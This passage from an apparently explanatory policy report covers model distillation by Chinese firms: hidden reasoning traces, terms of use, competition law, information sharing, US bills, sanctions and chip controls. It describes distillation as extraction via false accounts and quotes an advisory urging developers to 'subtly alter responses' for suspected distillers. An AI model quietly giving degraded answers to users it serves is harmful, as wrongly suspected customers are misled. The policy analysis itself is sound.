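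If hiding reasoning sets open-weight developers back by a month, criminals get a more capable free model a month later, but so do universities, hospitals and start-ups. That delay could be worthwhile for cyber or biological skills, where a month may help defenders, but it is harder to justify for mathematics or ordinary programming, where most uses are harmless. Customers of the closed models also lose access to the reasoning, whether or not any rival falls behind. Hiding reasoning would therefore be easier to justify if developers did it only on dangerous subjects. However, OpenAI's conclusion that full traces can teach skills beyond the work they record suggests that this would only partly succeed.

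### Terms of use and competition law

Developers' terms of use commonly forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train a competing one. OpenAI's policy of November 2026 also covers grading and data selection, and expressly forbids attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Because these rules are contracts, a developer can easily enforce them by closing an account, but it is harder to enforce them against a foreign firm that used a false name.

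Developers rely on contracts partly because ownership is unclear. Johnson (2026) called questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught" in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, a report on the accusation against Moonshot. A developer that trained its model on other people's writing is in an awkward position if it claims to own everything the model writes.

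Critics can object that such terms restrict competition, because customers pay for the answers and may use them for almost anything except building a rival product. A start-up that could have improved its model cheaply with these answers must instead pay human experts for the same kind of data, which favours companies that already have money.

The usual reply is that American law generally doesn't require a company to help its competitors, and that customers who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. The start-up can also train on the outputs of an open-weight model whose licence allows it. This defence is reasonable while there are several good alternatives, but it becomes weaker if all the leading developers impose the same ban and the best open-weight models fall further behind, because then no frontier model is available as a teacher on any terms.

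Competition law limits what rival developers may agree to, and developers that exchange information about customers could use it to shut out a legitimate start-up. CNAS says that uncertainty about how the law applies slows cooperation, and it proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirm that sharing technical signs of distillation is lawful. The two agencies took a similar position on sharing information about cyber threats in 2014, reasoning that the information was technical and limited and didn't include prices. Congress wrote that protection into law in 2015, but it may not cover distillation, because a distiller misuses an ordinary paid service and doesn't break into a network.

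The Stored Communications Act is another obstacle because it restricts when a company may disclose its customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the company's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether that exception covers regular sharing across an industry. CNAS suggests that companies share hashes of suspicious requests instead of the text. If two companies hold the same hash, they know that they received the same request without revealing its contents to each other. However, a distiller could avoid a match by changing one word, so the companies would need to use looser matching or combine the hashes with other signs.

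Agreeing on whom to punish also carries different legal risks from sharing network addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI recommends developers agree with their partners on when to act against accounts. Consistent rules would keep distillers from moving to the most lenient partner. But if several competitors jointly cut off the same customer, this would look more like a boycott, and a firm wrongly identified as a distiller could lose access to every leading model.

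### Information sharing so far

AI companies evidently still share some information about distillation despite legal doubts. The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a way to do so, and OpenAI used it to warn other developers about the replay attack of July 2026. OpenAI also continues to pass on signs of distillation to other AI companies.

As of June, however, Elon Musk's company xAI was not a member, and the American agencies later said Chinese firms had distilled its Grok models, among others. CNAS wants the forum to admit xAI and American resellers such as OpenRouter, who know which customer sent each request. Resellers earn money on every request, but they depend on access to the developers' models, so developers could make cooperation a condition of that access.

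CNAS also wants the NSA to tell developers what it knows about the people and networks behind anonymous accounts. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI likewise recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they see. The agencies advise them to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. Altered responses could harm customers whom a developer suspects by mistake.

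### What the US government has done

By early December 2026, the US government had issued accusations, advice and proposals about distillation, but its strongest action had been to restrict the supply of chips.

| Measure | Purpose | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 | Promises to inform developers about distillers and hold distillers to account | Issued 23 April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Public list of distillers, sanctions | Passed a House committee in April; not yet law in mid-November |
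| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Lets the Commerce Department control remote use of chips and models | CNAS was urging Congress to pass it in June |
| Bill on guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency | Advice on resisting distillation | Proposed in October |
| Joint advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI | Accuses six firms and advises developers | Published in September; not binding |
| Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist | Restricts exports to listed firms | No listings over distillation by mid-October; seven firms added in November over chips |

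H.R. 8283 would go furthest. It would require the State Department to regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. The committee that manages the Entity List would have to decide formally whether to add them to it, and the president could block their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. OpenAI supports legislation of this kind and stronger chip controls.

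何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, gives the main objections to the US bill on AI model theft. The bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of use, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. A developer could in effect widen a federal offence by rewriting its terms. The bill also requires little evidence before the government puts a firm on the public list, and may depend on what AI companies say about their competitors. 何 reports proposals to limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, and explicitly protect open-source and safety research. The narrower bill would still cover most of the large campaigns that developers have reported, since these mostly involved false accounts.

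Some of this conduct is probably illegal already. CNAS thinks using false credentials may count as wire fraud or unauthorised computer access. But according to 何, the White House considers existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate against large-scale distillation. A new law would still be hard to enforce against distillers and resellers in countries that don't cooperate, though sanctions could cut them off from American banks.

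The October bill is milder and has sponsors from both parties. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that the bill would have NIST write guidance on distillation. The guidance might mainly help smaller American developers, which can't afford security teams like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### Sanctions and chips

Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June a panel from several government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. As of mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

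Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List might not stop it from distilling American models. The list restricts exports of controlled items, and the Commerce Department doesn't count answers from a model's API as controlled items. CNAS therefore warns that American companies might still be allowed to serve a listed firm. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap. CNAS also proposes an emergency order that would forbid American companies to serve named Chinese developers and would block the assets of resellers that help them. If the developers continued, the government could block the developers' assets too. American frontier developers' own rules already keep most of their models out of China, so the order would add the most pressure on cloud companies and resellers.

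In November the government added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The rule contains no claim that any of them has done so. If such listings cut Moonshot off from computing power abroad, the firm's estimate suggests they could delay its models by more than hidden reasoning does.

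### Chinese models in American companies

Distillation policy also affects American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this practice, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the chairs consider the practice a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models.

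Companies that had to switch today would lose some capability, since Ergo is about three months behind K3.1 Pro. They could use closed American models, but they would give up control of the weights and access to the full reasoning. Better American open models would solve this problem, and universities could also use them as teachers. However, Chinese firms could then distill from the models' visible reasoning without needing false accounts. Supporting American open models therefore conflicts with preventing distillation, unless the government thinks the benefit of these models outweighs what rivals learn from them.

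### The Chinese position

The Chinese government denies the accusations and points out that firms in both countries use distillation. On that view, sanctions would punish Chinese companies for an ordinary technique and protect American ones from cheaper competitors. The argument is fair about the technique, but it doesn't address the accusations about false accounts.

Moonshot says K3's progress came mainly from its own architecture. 佘 agrees, citing a new training algorithm and new ways for the model to process long texts, which Moonshot could not have copied from Claude's answers. That is a good argument against the claim that Chinese firms only copy. But a firm can design its own architecture and still train on reasoning from another company's model, so Moonshot's inventions don't show where its training data came from.
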